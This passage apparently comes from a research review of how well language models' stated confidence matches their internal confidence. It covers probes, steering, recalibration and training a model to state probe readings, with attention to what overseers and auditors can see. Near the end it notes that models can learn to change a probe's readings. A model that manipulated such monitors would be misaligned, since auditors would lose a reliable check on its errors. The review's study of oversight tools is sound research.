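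The problem affects more than one family of models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 30 models on classification tasks and found only a weak average link between their stated confidence and their output probabilities. Instruction-tuned models had larger gaps between the two and worse calibration.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

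Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for such gaps. They trained one linear probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation and the second up to 85%. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite).

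This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model computes its stated confidence largely separately from anything that tracks its accuracy. Almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and two perpendicular probes can still give similar readings if the model's activity tends to vary along both directions together.

A second comparison used directions based on the average difference between high and low cases. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. An overseer may therefore get a more useful confidence rating by asking for it separately from the solution.

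### Internal confidence affects whether a model answers

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed a model's internal confidence and observed how its behavior changed. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They took the model's average activity on questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and subtracted its average activity on questions where that preference was weak. They then added this difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions, or subtracted it from that activity.

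The model normally abstained on 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. Because the researchers selected examples by the model's preference for answering over abstaining, the push may partly represent readiness to answer rather than a belief about being right.

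The result still matters for fitted calibration because a correction outside the model changes the confidence the overseer sees but not the internal confidence the model acts on. An overconfident model would keep answering questions it should decline.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found a signal that seemed to affect behaviour much less. They planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems. In all five model variants they tested, a linear probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. None of the four standard variants expressed doubt in any of its 258 responses. When asked for a confidence score, the models used only the extremes of the scale, and the error rates at the two extremes were indistinguishable.

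The same probes could not predict whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues had trained them to detect the planted error, so a probe trained directly on failures might have done better. The planted errors also lowered accuracy by only four to eight points, which left few additional failures to predict. An overseer who detects an error with such a probe still has to find out whether the final answer is wrong.

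### How much a probe learns from the question alone

A probe can predict whether a forecast will be right without finding anything private to the model, because some questions are hard for every model. The forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions whose articles contained the answer and on 26% to 33% of the others, so a probe could rank forecasts well by detecting whether the answer was in the articles. Consistent with this, probes that read the forecaster's activity before it began reasoning had an AUROC of about 0.76.

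Ghosh and colleagues tested whether simple features of a question could match their probes at predicting whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In nine of 11 tests on factual questions, a classifier that counted the words in the question did at least as well as a probe at the first layer where the probe became useful. Probes at later layers beat the classifier in all 11, but the researchers had kept only the tests in which a probe at some layer beat it.

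*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared different answers to the same question, which kept the question's difficulty constant. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.65 on this comparison, but above 0.9 on two of the datasets when measured across all questions. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most frequent answer. The probe mostly showed which questions the model could answer.

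The probe also missed firm misconceptions. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe gave that answer an average 67% chance of being correct. This is also the main weakness of using agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues found even less advantage in using internal activity. Gemma's activity just before its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for temperature-scaled output probabilities. The activity did predict those probabilities and the model's stated confidence, so it contained a good deal of information about how confident the model would appear, but it added little about whether the answer was right.

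*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Among 412 responses that had not yet given an answer after 48 pieces of text, a probe predicted the eventual outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the visible text. But only 45 of these responses were wrong, and a language model fine-tuned to read the text predicted outcomes better than the simple features did. Across questions, the probe did not beat every method that used the visible text.

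A better control, described in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), would be a probe that predicts the first model's errors from a second model's activity on the same questions. If this probe works equally well, the signal comes from the questions and not from the first model's self-knowledge. Sarfati and colleagues did not run this comparison.

### Labels and transfer

An overseer can use a probe without knowing where its signal comes from. But a probe is itself a correction fitted after training, so it needs labels and can fail when the data change. A fair comparison would therefore also recalibrate the model's stated confidence on the same labels. Xi and colleagues made this comparison for Qwen3-14B, fitting everything on trivia questions and testing it on three other sets of factual questions.

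| Calibration error (ECE) | Trivia | Average of three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.294 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.056 |

On trivia, rescaling the model's confidence with isotonic regression worked as well as the probe. On the other sets, the model's accuracy fell from 73% to between 7% and 44%, and the rescaled confidence was far too high. The probe's estimates tracked this drop much more closely. This is the clearest advantage of a probe in these studies, because both methods were fitted to the same labels.

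The advantage doesn't extend to every change of task. When Xi and colleagues applied the trivia probe to mathematics, its ranking still worked, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Damani and colleagues' probe also did badly on unfamiliar datasets, worse than a classifier that read the text of the answers.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on about 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 145 harder competition problems, with four answers to each. For an ordinary Qwen3-8B model, the probe's calibration error was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative. For a version of the model that had learned to state calibrated confidence, isotonic regression on the stated confidence had a lower error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The paper gives this difference as 0.040, although the two figures differ by 0.018. The stated confidence has the lower error either way.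 The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

The choice also depends on the measure. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than a probe (0.037 against 0.050) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.152). Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the base rate. An overseer with target labels could use a probe for the ranking and then rescale its output.

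### Training a model to state what a probe reads

Users who see only a model's text can't use a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore tried to train the model to state the probe's readings as its confidence. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score. In one example, the model had said with 85% confidence that York was an early European City of Culture. The right answer was Glasgow, but the probe's score lowered the confidence only to 66%. Another model filtered out responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, and the researchers trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

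Training lowered the model's calibration error on the three other sets from 0.542 to 0.113, or to 0.099 when every answer to a question got that question's average probe score. The same training with the original numbers left the error at 0.522. Training on the model's actual success rate on each question lowered it only to 0.227, even though those labels were more accurate than the probe's. The researchers suggest that the model can learn a ranking that its activity already contains, but can only memorize what its activity doesn't contain.

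Training directly on right and wrong outcomes, without a probe, did nearly as well. ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence figure with a Brier score, had a calibration error of 0.125 and better ranking than the model trained on the probe's scores (an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.783). But when a response also gave a confidence during the reasoning, the final figure differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on the probe's scores.

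A related attempt failed at first. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) started with a small Gemma model whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe reached 0.805. He trained the model to state how often its ten sampled answers to a question were right. His original plan kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly, so nearly every training example had high confidence, and the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell to 0.509.

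Including the other questions raised AUROC to 0.774, in an analysis Cacioli had not planned in advance. The model now almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those given 5% were right 22% of the time. A temperature of about 2.4 would bring both confidence levels almost exactly into line with these accuracies.

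Miao and Ungar changed the stated confidence without retraining the model. They used a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a mathematics problem, then adjusted the model's internal activity until its average stated confidence matched the estimate. This lowered the calibration error of Mistral-7B from 0.351 to 0.033 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.360 to 0.107. The procedure averaged 50 ratings per question. An overseer who already has the probe could report the probe's estimate instead.

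### What a corrected number can hide

Rescaling stated confidence doesn't change the model's internal activity. If a fitted map lowers a stated confidence of 93% to 70%, a probe can still read everything from that activity that it could read before.

However, an auditor who sees only the 70% can't tell that this model overclaims by 23 points, because the report looks the same as one from a model that stated 70% in the first place. Overclaiming of that size may be a sign of a fault in training that also affects what the model does, such as how readily it answers.

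The corrected number also hides differences between cases. Suppose a model states 93% for two answers, and a probe gives one 95% and the other 45%. An auditor who sees the probe's readings would know to check the second answer first.

Training a model to state the probe's reading also removes this warning, because the stated confidence and the probe then tend to agree even where the probe is wrong, as with firm misconceptions. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether such training would improve or degrade the internal signal. Researchers have also shown that models can learn to change a probe's readings. An auditor therefore has reason to train a separate probe on fresh labels and to keep its readings out of the model's training.
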